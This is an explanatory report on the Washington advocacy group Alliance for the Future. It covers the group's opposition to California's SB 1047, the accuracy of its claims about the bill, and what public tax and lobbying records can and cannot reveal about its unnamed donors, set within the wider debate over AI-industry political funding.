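# The launch funding and undisclosed donors of Alliance for the Future

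## The group, its leaders and its campaign against SB 1047

Alliance for the Future (AFTF) is an advocacy group in Washington, D.C., that campaigns against regulation of artificial intelligence, especially regulation based on fears of an AI catastrophe. Brian Chau, a former machine-learning engineer who writes a newsletter on politics and AI, co-founded the group and served as its executive director. It launched publicly in early March 2024 with an article on X. AFTF is a 501(c)(4), a tax-exempt "social welfare" organisation that may lobby without limit and need not publish its donors' names. In its first year it campaigned against SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed safety duties on the developers of the largest AI models.

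### Aims and leaders

The group's founding manifesto rests on the principle that the law should punish harmful acts rather than restrict technology. Alliance for the Future gave the example of the programming language C++. The law punishes people who use C++ to hack or defraud, but not other C++ programmers or the language's inventors. The group described AI as a process, more like statistics than like oil, that nearly every company would soon use, so a regulator of AI would end up supervising the whole economy. It therefore opposed new agencies and licensing schemes, which it saw as ways to shut out newer competitors. It also defended open-source models, which are released for anyone to use and modify. Training a large model can cost tens of millions of dollars in hardware alone. An open release spares others that expense, lets engineers without wealth or institutional backing take part,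 and allows outsiders to find security flaws.

The C++ argument works well for fraud and identity theft, two of the manifesto's own examples, because the police can catch the offender afterwards. It is weaker for a weapon that kills thousands of people, because punishment would come too late. Much of the later dispute over SB 1047 was about whether AI makes harm on that scale realistic. The group thought it did not, and attributed the opposing view to "techno-nihilists" backed by billions of dollars. The manifesto ended with an appeal for donations to the group.

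*About Us*, a page from what appears to be a March 2026 copy of Alliance for the Future's website, lists three board members. Perry Metzger, the chairman, is a computer scientist and consultant who runs an AI start-up that has not yet shown its product in public. Guillaume Verdon is the founder and chief executive of Extropic, which makes AI hardware. Jon Askonas is an assistant professor of politics at the Catholic University of America and a senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that also criticised SB 1047. Metzger and Verdon therefore have a stake in how governments treat the AI industry, but this is not evidence that either of their businesses funded the group.

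In a February 2025 podcast interview, almost a year after the launch, Chau traced the group's founding to President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI (The Jim Rutt Show, *Transcript of EP 283*). He recalled that people in the field feared the order would affect them directly and damage open source, and that each thought someone should act but was too busy to do it. After a few supporters, whom he did not name, encouraged him, Chau volunteered and moved to Washington. The manifesto fits this account at least in part, since the group used it to blame the same order for political bias in Google's Gemini model.

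Verdon's seat on the board raised the question of how far AFTF was an arm of effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a movement he co-founded that wants AI to advance as fast as possible and opposes most regulation of it. Chau resisted that description, telling Politico shortly after the launch that e/acc takes positions on the meaning of life and the grand scale of humanity, whereas he was a practical person and AFTF a much more practical organisation. He said he would support, or at least not oppose, a law that targeted bad actors with a negligible burden on ordinary users. *Alliance for the Future director Brian Chau has history of racist, sexist remarks*, an investigation by the AI newsletter Transformer mainly about those remarks, nonetheless called the group "closely linked" to e/acc and pointed to Verdon's seat. The two descriptions are compatible, since a lobbying group can share a leader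 and most of its policy with a movement without adopting its philosophy.

### SB 1047 and AFTF's part in the opposition

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The spring version covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or models that performed as well as those; a later amendment added a cost threshold of $100 million. The final version, according to Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), required developers to take reasonable care against catastrophes such as a mass-casualty weapon or a cyberattack causing over $500 million in damage, follow a written safety protocol, undergo a yearly outside audit, and keep the ability to shut down models under their control. The state Senate passed the bill by 32 votes to 1 in May, as Fortune (2024) reported. Amendments in August weakened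 it considerably. They replaced a planned regulator, the Frontier Model Division, with a smaller Board of Frontier Models, replaced the criminal penalty of perjury with civil liability, and let the attorney general sue only when critical harm had occurred or was imminent. The legislature passed this version the same month, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, which Hyperdimensional's *What Comes After SB 1047?* quotes, he still agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

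AFTF issued a call to action against the bill in the spring of 2024, and Chau wrote against it through the summer. In *California Lawmakers Face Backlash Over Doomsday-Driven AI Bill*, written for the libertarian magazine Reason, he warned of unintended consequences for the whole country. In September he signed an *Open Letter* asking Newsom to veto the bill. The list of 228 signatories gives Chau's affiliation as AFTF and also includes Verdon, who signed for Extropic.

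These were modest contributions to a large campaign. *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, a page from the technology trade association Chamber of Progress, lists AFTF among the bill's opponents. Other opponents included the California Chamber of Commerce, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), the start-up accelerator Y Combinator and the former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi. No one can separate AFTF's influence on the veto from theirs. The campaign also does not indicate the size of the group's budget, since a very small staff could manage a web page, some articles and a signature.

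### The disputed claims

In its call to action, AFTF said the planned Frontier Model Division would answer to nobody, hold "police powers" and be able to jail model developers "for the thoughtcrime of doing AI research". Transformer, which quoted these lines, called the claims false.

The bill did provide for such a Division, inside California's Department of Technology. Under the 16 April version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), its staff would review developers' yearly compliance reports, publish summaries of them, write safety guidance, charge fees to cover their costs and advise the attorney general on possible violations. The Division could spend the fees only after the legislature had appropriated the money. Its staff could not arrest anyone or bring a case. The attorney general would enforce the law and could file a civil suit. The closest thing to an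 investigative power was a requirement that operators of large computing clusters hand over certain records on request. Lawyers also use "police power" to mean a state's general authority to protect health and safety, but few readers would take it that way next to a threat of jail.

Chau wrote of unelected bureaucrats changing the standards at will, which was a more reasonable complaint about the Division than calling it a police force. Developers without an exemption had to implement its guidance, and their safety protocols had to meet any further criteria it set. The Division could therefore tighten the law considerably without another vote in the legislature.

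The jail claim is based on the bill's perjury provisions. Under the April text, a developer who could reasonably rule out dangerous capabilities in a model could take a "limited duty exemption" from most of the bill's requirements, but had to certify its grounds under penalty of perjury. Developers without an exemption had to file a yearly certification under the same penalty. Lying on either form would have been a crime, and the legislature's lawyers noted in their digest that the bill expanded the scope of perjury.

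Some opponents drew broader conclusions from this than others. a16z's *SB 1047* makes the narrow claim that a developer who misrepresented a model's capabilities to the Division could go to jail for perjury, which is correct if the misrepresentation is deliberate. Y Combinator argued more broadly that developers could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software. Chau similarly wrote in his newsletter, From the New World, that the bill would incarcerate developers who failed to predict how others would use their models. He cited a Senate committee's estimate that the perjury clause might cost counties hundreds of thousands of dollars in extra incarceration.

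Wiener replied on 1 July 2024 in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024). He addressed it to the two firms rather than AFTF, but his answer applies equally to the call to action. He wrote that perjury requires knowingly making a false statement, so an honest mistake, a wrong prediction about a model, or harm the model later causes would not qualify. The April text of the bill supports this. A developer who wrongly claimed an exemption in good faith remained in compliance by reporting the error within 30 days of the end of training and taking the model out of operation until it met the bill's other requirements.

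Brookings reached the same conclusion from California's perjury law and added that prosecutors rarely bring such charges. In *Q and A on Proposed SB 1047*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who supported the bill's general approach, put the number of perjury prosecutions at a few hundred a year, nearly all for blatant lies. The rarity of prosecutions is the weaker part of this defence, because a criminal penalty worries the executive who has to sign the form even if it is seldom used, and some critics feared that an ambitious prosecutor might use it. Still, no clause of the bill made AI research a crime. The committee's cost estimate shows that officials allowed for some perjury convictions, but not that anyone could go to prison for an honest error.

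Chau also said the bill had been "fast tracked", which Wiener denied. Mowshowitz judged the claim "seemingly incorrect" and noted the bill had gone to two policy committees. One of them, the California Senate Judiciary Committee, produced a 38-page analysis.

Chau had a stronger case on open source. The bill defined a "derivative model" broadly enough to include any modified copy of a model and any combination of a model with other software, and he argued that the original developer could be held responsible for what other people did with it. Mowshowitz, who thought most objections to the bill were mistaken, agreed with this one because the clause set no limit on how much retraining a third party could do before responsibility passed to them. Chau's example was less convincing. He imagined a model that writes a harmless introductory email, to which a criminal attaches a link to malware. An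 ordinary phishing email falls far short of the bill's definition of a hazardous capability, which required mass casualties, at least $500 million in damage of certain kinds, or a threat of comparable severity. The harm also had to be significantly more difficult to cause without such a model.

When the August amendments removed the perjury penalty, Chau acknowledged the improvement, writing in From the New World's *The Endgame of California's Anti-AI Bill* that the bill would now fine researchers into bankruptcy instead of jailing them. He also treated the change as proof that Wiener's earlier denials had been false. It does not prove this, because a legislator may drop a clause that has become a political burden, whatever its legal effect. Brookings doubted that the change would make much practical difference. Chau also insisted that the Frontier Model Division had disappeared "in name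 only". The new board kept the power to issue guidance and adjust the thresholds for covered models, but it did not take over the Division's whole role. Under the amended bill, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), developers would send their statements of compliance to the attorney general.

### After the veto

Chau left his post as executive director sometime between September 2024 and March 2026. He signed the veto letter under that title in September 2024 and still referred to AFTF as "we" on the podcast in February 2025, but the March 2026 copy of the website lists him under "Alumni" as former executive director.

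In March 2025, Alliance for the Future's *Response to a NSF/OSTP Request for Information* (2025) answered a federal request for ideas on a national AI plan by calling for "permissionless" development. By then the group's main cause was federal preemption, under which Congress would override state laws on AI. On 28 May 2025, Alliance for the Future (2025) urged the Senate to pause new AI-specific state laws while leaving technology-neutral protections in force. The proposal applied the same principle as the manifesto and would have stopped bills like SB 1047 in every state. That October, the group again asked for a single national framework in comments to the White House science office.

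Neil Siefring, a former senior staffer in the House of Representatives and now a senior fellow at AFTF, has more recently signed two coalition letters for the group. Americans for Prosperity, a conservative advocacy group, organised the first, *AFP Federal AI Preemption Coalition Letter* (2026), in January. In the second, which Independent Women (2026) published on 24 March, the signatories asked Congress to adopt President Trump's national AI framework. That letter is the latest dated sign of activity by AFTF.

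## What is known about its budget and donors

AFTF's manifesto and website give no budget and name no donors, and Chau mentioned neither in a long interview a year after the launch. The only two facts on record about the group's money are that it asked for donations from the start and that a lobbying firm registered to work for it in Washington in February 2025. The registration means AFTF very probably spent some money, but neither fact shows how much it raised or from whom.

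### What the group and its director have said

Alliance for the Future ended its manifesto by telling readers that the best way to achieve its goal was to donate. Just before that, the group said it could set terms "beneficial to the AI industry at large, not just to a few companies". This reads like a pitch to people who work in AI, but it does not show that any of them donated. The group also called itself a coalition of entrepreneurs, technologists and policy experts, without saying whether the members had contributed money. As a 501(c)(4), AFTF generally could not offer donors the tax deduction that charities can.

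Chau came closest to discussing AFTF's backers when he told The Jim Rutt Show of encouragement from "a few people who have been really supportive" of the group. He did not say whether they had given money or other help, such as advice or introductions, and the host never asked who paid for AFTF. Chau said more about funding on the other side. He called Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook who funds work on AI safety, the "chief AI doomer" and said that organisations Moskovitz funded had proposed legislation giving regulators emergency powers over AI. He also repeated the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen's account of a meeting about AI regulation under Biden, but did not describe Andreessen as a supporter of AFTF.

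Chau gave at least two other podcast interviews about the new group. The episode notes from CSPI, a think tank, include a donation link but no amounts or donors. The notes for Upstream's *Brian Chau on Spreading Informed AI Optimism* list topics such as doomsday predictions, executive orders and open-source models, but not AFTF's funding. Both sets of notes are only summaries, so funding may still have come up briefly in either interview.

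Alliance for the Future's website also gives little information about its costs. The March 2026 copy lists five current team members: the three board members, Neil Siefring, and the intellectual property lawyer Van Lindberg, who is called a "distinguished scholar". It does not include whether the group pays any of them. Board members and fellows may be volunteers or salaried, so the list is not enough to work out the payroll.

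Alliance for the Future's *Why We Signed the Coalition Letter on Federal AI Preemption* gives policy reasons for signing the letter that Americans for Prosperity organised and does not mention money. Advocacy groups often sign each other's letters, so the signature is not evidence that Americans for Prosperity funds AFTF.

### What a tax return would show

Most US nonprofits must file a yearly return with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax authority, and the public can read it. Which form a group files depends on its size. ProPublica's *America First Legal Foundation*, a page in the news organisation's database of nonprofit returns, lists the thresholds. A group with less than $200,000 in revenue and less than $500,000 in assets may file the shorter Form 990-EZ, and a group above either limit files the full Form 990. A group that takes in less than $50,000 can instead send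 Form 990-N, an electronic "postcard" confirming that it still exists. The IRS also lets a group in its first year send the postcard if its donations and pledges total no more than $75,000.

The page also shows how much a full return can reveal about a group without identifying its donors. America First Legal Foundation, a conservative legal charity, took in $31,973,002 in 2024, 98.4 per cent of it from contributions. The page names the charity's officers and best-paid staff, but not its contributors, and gives their pay, including $527,414 for its president, Stephen Miller. It also shows that the charity's revenue rose from about $6.4 million in 2021 to $44.4 million in 2022, then fell to $9.6 million in 2023. AFTF's revenue may also have varied, so a return for its launch year could be a poor guide to what it had later.

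A 501(c)(4) generally uses Schedule B, an attachment to Form 990 or 990-EZ, to list each contributor who gave $5,000 or more during the year. The public copy can show the size of each gift but leaves out the contributors' names and addresses, so a reader may learn that one anonymous donor supplied most of a group's income.

Until 2018, a 501(c)(4) had to give the IRS the names of its large donors in confidence. The IRS dropped the requirement that year, but in 2019 a federal court in Montana set the change aside because the agency had not first invited public comment. The Treasury then took public comment and issued the same change as a regulation in May 2020. A 501(c)(4) now reports the amounts of large gifts to the IRS without the donors' names, but it must keep the names in its own records in case the agency asks for them.

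The public could not see donors' names even before the regulation. But AFTF launched almost four years after the rule took effect, so its yearly returns would not have given the IRS a list of donors that could later emerge from government files. The IRS would have to ask for one, for example during an audit.

### An invented example

Suppose a 501(c)(4) has a total income of $150,000 in one year, made up of $90,000 from a retired investor, $56,000 from another nonprofit and $4,000 from an engineer. The group and its donors are invented, and the figures are not an estimate for AFTF.

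Because the group's revenue is below $200,000, it can file Form 990-EZ if its assets are below $500,000. That form shows the $150,000 the group received, what it spent, what it had left at the end of the year, and its officers' names and pay. The public copy of Schedule B also lists two contributions, of $90,000 and $56,000. The engineer's gift is too small to be listed there. The two listed contributions total $146,000, so the other $4,000 came in smaller gifts, but the filing doesn't show how many people gave them.

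The nonprofit donor may still be identified. If it files a full Form 990, it must list each US organisation to which it granted more than $5,000, so its return would show the $56,000 grant to the group. The investor, who supplied 60 per cent of the group's money, files no public return and would remain anonymous unless the investor or the group disclosed the name.

If the same group had received only $40,000, it could have sent the postcard, and the public would have learned little more than that its income was below the limit. With $250,000, it would have had to file the full form, which would have disclosed more about its spending and management but not the investor's name.

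### Looking for AFTF's own returns

It is not publicly known which of the three forms AFTF has filed. If its financial year follows the calendar year, its 2024 return was due in May 2025 and its 2025 return in May 2026. A six-month extension, the longest ordinarily available, would move those dates to November 2025 and November 2026. A nonprofit must give copies of its three most recent returns to anyone who asks, so readers can request them directly instead of waiting for a database to publish them.

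A group's absence from such a database would not prove that it has a small budget. ProPublica leaves out groups that file only the IRS e-Postcard, so the group might be missing because its income is very small. It might also have filed late or under another legal name, or the IRS might not yet have released its return.

The safest way to identify a tax return as AFTF's is by the group's tax number, which AFTF does not give in its manifesto or on its *About Us* page. The next best way is to check the list of officers, which should include some of Metzger, Askonas and Verdon. An early return should also list Chau.

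These checks are necessary because several organisations have similar names. Alliance for a Better Future is a separate group in Virginia that also works on AI. The AI Alliance is a coalition of companies and research institutions. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a type of political committee that must report its donors. Alliance For The Future Of Israel is another separate organisation. CSPI's episode notes shorten AFTF's name to "AFF", which could also refer to the American Future Fund, a much older political nonprofit with no known connection to AFTF.

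### Donors who appear in other records

Outsiders can sometimes trace contributions to a 501(c)(4) like Alliance for the Future. Issue One, a nonpartisan advocacy group, used public sources to trace $87,551,309 in contributions made to the American Future Fund, also a 501(c)(4), between January 2010 and December 2016, according to ProPublica's *American Future Fund "Dark Money" Contributions*.

However, this method is slow and often leads only to another group that does not name its donors. Future Forward USA Action, a nonprofit that supported the Democratic campaign in the 2024 presidential election, received $173 million from three other nonprofits that do not disclose their own donors. Sludge (2026) reported that the grants became public through the three groups' tax filings almost two years after the election. If a nonprofit gave money to AFTF in 2024 or 2025, its tax return might likewise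 reveal the grant but not the original donor.

Companies sometimes disclose their connections to groups that do not name their donors. In a separate investigation, Sludge (2026) found that Google and Amazon had done so for the Innovative Future Collective, which takes congressional staff on tours of technology companies.

No known grant or company disclosure names AFTF as a recipient. If individuals or private companies funded the group, there may be no such record, because they don't have to publish lists of the advocacy groups they support. The lack of a known grant is therefore only weak evidence that AFTF had no wealthy backer.

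### Lobbying records

Hilltop Advocacy, a consulting firm in Rancho Mission Viejo, California, registered as a federal lobbyist for AFTF, effective 17 February 2025. The registration describes the client as a nonprofit in the District of Columbia that advocates on AI issues, so the client is very unlikely to be one of the similarly named groups. The firm's contact person has the same surname as Neil Siefring, AFTF's senior fellow, but that does not establish a connection between the firm and the group.

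The registration gives no dollar amount. Since January 2025, a lobbying firm has generally not had to register for a client from whom it expects to earn $3,500 or less in a quarter, according to guidance from the U.S. House of Representatives. If Hilltop registered because it had to, it expected to earn more than $3,500 a quarter for its work on AFTF's behalf, but some firms register before they need to as a precaution.

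A lobbying firm's quarterly reports come closer to an actual sum. On the U.S. Senate's *Lobbying Report* form, the firm estimates its lobbying income from each client to the nearest $10,000, or ticks a box if the income was below $5,000. Hilltop's reports are therefore the most direct place to look for money spent on AFTF's behalf, but a sum in them would not prove that AFTF had paid all of it, because the estimate includes payments that anyone else makes for the client's lobbying. The sum also would not be AFTF's budget, because the group could have spent money on salaries, research or publicity as well.

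Lobbying law requires a registrant to name any outside organisation that contributes more than $5,000 in a quarter towards the lobbying and actively helps to plan, supervise or control it. This could cover a company that helped to direct AFTF's lobbying, but not an individual donor or an organisation that gave money and left the decisions to AFTF.

Work that AFTF did itself is harder to trace. An organisation with its own lobbyists does not have to register if it expects to spend no more than $16,000 a quarter on lobbying, so it could spend up to $64,000 a year without filing a report. Articles, podcasts and general research do not normally count as lobbying, so a group that concentrates on public argument can spend much more than that without having to report it.

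Hilltop registered almost five months after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, and federal reports do not cover lobbying of state legislatures. Money spent on the SB 1047 campaign would appear, if anywhere, in filings with California's secretary of state. Organisations that employ lobbyists or hire a lobbying firm there must report their payments every quarter and name the bills they tried to influence. An organisation without a lobbyist must also report if it spends $5,000 or more in a quarter on influencing state decisions. These reports cover spending and do not include a general list of donors.

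It is not known whether AFTF filed any report in California. Its known work against SB 1047 was modest and may have cost less than $5,000 a quarter. If so, AFTF could have had a large budget for its work in Washington and still had nothing to report in California.

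## The argument over its unnamed donors

AFTF's funders never became much of a public issue. Reporters wrote about the group's ideas and its director in 2024, but no known article names a donor or mentions asking who the donors were. Most of the arguments about disclosure come from disputes over much richer organisations. They apply only partly to AFTF, because it campaigns on policy and has no known record of spending on elections.

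### Press coverage

Politico interviewed Chau about a week after the launch. The published version, edited and condensed, covers e/acc, open-source models and existing law, but includes no question about who paid for the group. In the closest question, Politico compared AI with cryptocurrency and asked whether AI super PACs were coming. Chau replied, without mentioning money, that crypto involved more litigation and that AI would attract a broader political coalition.

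In its 2024 investigation, Transformer reported remarks by Chau that it described as racist and sexist, and it disputed the group's claims about SB 1047. The investigation did not name any donors or discuss the group's funding.

A reader commenting on *AI 55 Keep Clauding Along*, a March 2024 issue of Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, wondered how much leverage AFTF could obtain and said they had never heard of Chau.

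Reporters did look into industry money elsewhere. In 2024 Politico described a loosely coordinated campaign against strict AI rules, led by IBM and Meta, that also included Nvidia, Andreessen Horowitz and the libertarian billionaire Charles Koch. AFTF was new and apparently small, which probably explains the lack of interest in its funding better than any reluctance to investigate opponents of strict AI rules.

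Some coverage of SB 1047 was lopsided. *California's Controversial AI Bill*, Friedman's guide for the technology publication Pirate Wires, said that one of the bill's co-sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, got most of its money from Open Philanthropy, Dustin Moskovitz's grant-making organisation, but did not say who funded any of the bill's opponents.

### The case for disclosure and AFTF's case

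Few people will read a long technical bill, so a campaign against one asks them to trust its account of the text. If they know who paid for the campaign, they can judge how carefully to check that account. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) makes a broader version of this argument. The nonprofit, which favours tighter campaign finance rules, counted more than $180 million that AI developers, executives and investors gave to super PACs and undisclosed-donor groups ahead of the 2026 midterm elections. It argued that such concentrated spending drowns out ordinary citizens and called for reforms including stronger transparency rules.

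Two of AFTF's three board members run AI companies, so critics can also reasonably ask whether people with a stake in the industry paid for the group. However, much of the Campaign Legal Center's case concerns candidates who owe their seats to a donor, and nothing suggests that AFTF helped elect anyone.

In its manifesto, Alliance for the Future presented itself as the weaker side, claiming to be "the voice of ordinary users, builders, and founders" and warning of a "well-funded opposition". Chau identified that opposition in From the New World's *Block SB 1047*, where he described the movement behind the bill as "funded by big tech donors" and cited Moskovitz and Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the crypto exchange FTX. Moskovitz was a good example, but Bankman-Fried was a poor one by then because FTX had collapsed in November 2022.

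Politico's 2023 article *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy had granted $97 million to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, $15.5 million that spring to the think tank RAND for work on AI and biosecurity, and $5.2 million to the Center for AI Safety. AFTF is unlikely to have had comparable funding. Its picture of a small group facing rich opponents was probably accurate for AFTF itself, but not for the wider contest over AI regulation, where its side included Andreessen Horowitz and several of the world's largest technology companies.

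AFTF has made no known statement defending its decision to keep its donors' names private. Its best argument would be that a small group needs supporters more than a rich one does, and would lose some of them if donating meant joining a public fight.

### Industry positions and industry money

The evidence that AI companies funded AFTF consists mainly of the group's opinions and associations. Chamber of Progress listed AFTF under "Industry Groups" among SB 1047's opponents, but the label was loose, because the same heading included a quotation from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank.

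The manifesto's quotations from the wealthy technology investors Marc Andreessen and Peter Thiel are even weaker evidence that either man donated. Both lines come from published essays, Andreessen's from October 2023 and Thiel's from 2009, so anyone could have copied them. AFTF also quoted the AI scientist Yann LeCun and the economics writer James Pethokoukis, and nobody would take that as a sign that they had donated.

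A group's position is good evidence of industry funding only if the group would have been unlikely to hold it without the money. Verdon was promoting effective accelerationism before AFTF existed, and would presumably have opposed SB 1047 without being paid to. AI companies also disagree with one another about regulation, so knowing that a group has industry money would not be enough to predict its position. Anthropic has given tens of millions of dollars to a group that wants stronger safeguards, while OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is among the largest donors to a network that wants lighter rules.

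The suspicion of industry funding is still reasonable. When the founders of Andreessen Horowitz and other investors began funding election campaigns in 2025, they backed a programme close to AFTF's, with light regulation and one national framework in place of state laws. This makes it more plausible that someone in the industry also funded AFTF a year earlier, but it does not show whether anyone did, or who.

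SB 1047 would have affected Verdon's hardware company only indirectly. Board members of small nonprofits often donate, and if Verdon or Metzger did, he would be funding a cause he already led in public. Readers could see his interest from the list of directors. They would learn much more if a large gift turned out to come from a company with no visible connection to the group.

### Does it matter who paid for a claim?

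Readers can check many of AFTF's claims without knowing who its donors are. Brookings' answer to the "thoughtcrime" allegation would be the same whether the group's money came from a chip company or from hundreds of students. Chau's better argument, about developers' responsibility for modified copies of their models, would be equally sound if a company that stood to gain had paid him to make it.

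Forecasts are harder to check. Chau wrote that the bill would "devastate California’s lead in AI research", which nobody could test after the veto. Readers have to rely partly on the forecaster's judgement, and a financial interest is a reason to trust that judgement less. It is also a reason to look for what a campaign has left out, since a sponsor can influence which facts a group mentions without making it say anything false.

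The donors' identities would be direct evidence for or against one claim AFTF made, that it spoke for ordinary users, builders and founders. A long list of small donations from engineers would support the claim. If most of the money came from one venture capital firm, the claim would be much harder to believe, although the group might still hold views that many engineers share.

Chau's own arguments also count against treating donors as irrelevant. He cited the funding of SB 1047's supporters as a reason to distrust them, both in his article on the bill and on The Jim Rutt Show the following year. If that argument is fair, his opponents may question AFTF's funding too. Otherwise, he should have kept to the text of the bill, where he had at least one good objection.

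### Retaliation and the two court cases

The main legal argument for donor privacy comes from *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958). Alabama had demanded that the NAACP, the civil rights organisation, hand over the names and addresses of all its members in the state. The NAACP refused, and a state court fined it $100,000 for contempt. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the NAACP, which had shown that members whose names became known had lost jobs and faced economic reprisals and threats of violence. The Court reasoned that forced disclosure under those conditions would stop people from joining and so violate their freedom of association.

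*Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021) extended this protection. The foundation is the charitable affiliate of Americans for Prosperity, the group whose coalition letter AFTF later signed. California required charities that raised money in the state to give its attorney general an unredacted Schedule B naming their large donors. The state promised to keep the names confidential but had accidentally put nearly 2,000 schedules online. The Court voted six to three to strike down the requirement for all charities, including those whose donors had nothing to fear. The majority found that California collected tens of thousands of lists a year and seldom used them to investigate fraud. Justice Sonia Sotomayor argued in dissent that a charity should first have to show that disclosure would expose its own donors to harm.

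Neither *United States v. Harriss* (1954) nor *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010) gives political donors a general right to secrecy. In *Harriss*, the Supreme Court let Congress require paid lobbyists to report who was funding them. *Citizens United* freed companies to spend without limit on elections, but eight of the nine justices also upheld disclosure rules for election advertising. The limits of compelled disclosure are still in dispute. In August, People United for Privacy Foundation (2026) and three other organisations filed a Supreme Court brief supporting the challenger in a case about whether a state may compel the disclosure of "any and all donors" to groups engaged in political speech.

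There is little evidence that AFTF's donors would face retaliation. Chau did not mention fear of reprisals when he explained why others had left it to him to start the group. Verdon promoted effective accelerationism under the pseudonym "Based Beff Jezos" until Forbes identified him in December 2023, yet he joined AFTF's board under his own name a few months later. Donors might also have wished to avoid association with Chau's remarks after Transformer published them, but public criticism of that sort is much milder than what NAACP members faced in Alabama.

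Retaliation by the government is a more serious possibility, because AI companies depend on it for contracts and permissions. Transformer's *What’s happened to MAGA’s $100m AI push?* recounts an October 2025 report by NBC News that the White House was displeased with AI industry donations to Leading the Future, a super PAC that had supported Democrats as well as Republicans. Its main donors kept giving. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz had each given $12.5 million by the start of 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026), and $25 million by November. The founder of a small start-up with one federal contract is more vulnerable to a president's displeasure than a billionaire is, and might reasonably decide not to give at all. The argument for anonymity is therefore better for modest donors than for the very rich ones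 who interest critics most.

### One rule for both sides

Some people would ask both sides to disclose the same things, so that nobody has to argue about each group's motives or decide first which side is more suspect. Four organisations show how uneven disclosure is now.

Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, was fairly open about its money. Its main funders were Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, and it published its grants, so Politico could report that Open Philanthropy had set aside nearly $3 million in 2022 for the first fellows of the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that places technology specialists in Congress and federal agencies. An Open Philanthropy spokesman would not say how much it had spent on the fellows since, and Horizon's director did not say what share of Horizon's current funding came from Open Philanthropy.

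Critics saw a conflict of interest because Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic and the fellows were working on AI legislation. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted "full disclosure of where these folks are coming from". Moskovitz replied that any profit from the investment would go to his philanthropic work, and Horizon said it did not pursue particular policies. Disclosure let readers weigh the criticism against these replies, which they cannot do for AFTF because its donors are unnamed.

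Leading the Future, the largest network on the side of light regulation, reports its donors because it is a super PAC. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, named Greg Brockman and his wife Anna among its biggest donors, alongside Andreessen and Horowitz. The network announced about $100 million at its launch in August 2025, and Sludge's *AI Boom on K Street* (2026) noted that it later advertised a war chest of $125 million. Official filings released in January 2026 showed $50.8 million raised, so the advertised sums probably included promises of future gifts. The network ended the midterms with just over $20 million.

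Even these filings have gaps. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), summarising an analysis by The Intercept, reports that the network routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations and that a watchdog alleges a breach of disclosure rules. The allegation appears to concern where the network's money went rather than who gave it.

The super PAC Leading the Future also has a nonprofit offshoot, Build American AI, which need not name its donors. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* reported at the nonprofit's launch that it planned to spend at least $10 million on advertising by the following spring. Transformer's *The tech non-profit sending most of its money to the consultancy* says the nonprofit's head oversaw a $10 million advertising campaign for federal preemption. Leading the Future is its only known funder,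 and its total income is not public. Build American AI is more like AFTF than the other groups compared here because it has the same legal form and main cause, though its advertising alone probably cost far more than anything AFTF has done.

Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) with three attached super PACs, is on the other side and favours AI safeguards. It announced on 30 June 2026 that it had raised more than $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*. According to Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group* (2026), Anthropic had given $20 million of this and promised another $20 million in July, which would take the total past $100 million. More than $60 million of the June total came from other sources, and the public knows the names behind only a small part of it.

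Some donors are known because they gave directly to the super PACs. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million. Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at Berkeley, gave $500,000. Anthropic barred the use of its own gifts for elections, so Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* concluded in April that at least $5.5 million passed on to the super PACs must have come from anonymous donors. The nonprofit gave nearly $10 million more to its Democratic super PAC in the second quarter, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*. By the same reasoning, the anonymous total was about $15 million by the summer.

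Transformer found it ironic that Public First Action had unnamed donors while campaigning for AI companies to be more transparent, and noted that its main opponent, Leading the Future, had disclosed the donors to its super PAC. Public First Action declined to discuss its donors. Cohen told Transformer that the arrangement "seems pretty standard". It is standard in Washington, but that does not answer the complaint. The undisclosed donations also make it difficult to tell which side has more money. Axios concluded in July that safety groups were "far behind industry fundraising", but it was comparing super PAC accounts, and most of Public First Action's money had gone to the nonprofit.

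The comparison helps AFTF in one respect, because Transformer objected mainly to anonymous money reaching super PACs. It allowed that funding transparency is arguably not vital for ordinary issue advocacy, such as events and polling. A rule based on that distinction would require Public First Action to name the donors behind its election money but would not affect AFTF or Build American AI. A wider rule could cover every group that campaigns for or against legislation. To protect the small supporters for whom anonymity matters most, it could apply only to gifts above a fairly high threshold and exempt donors who can show a real risk of reprisals. Either rule would treat both sides alike, but only the wider one could reveal who funded AFTF.
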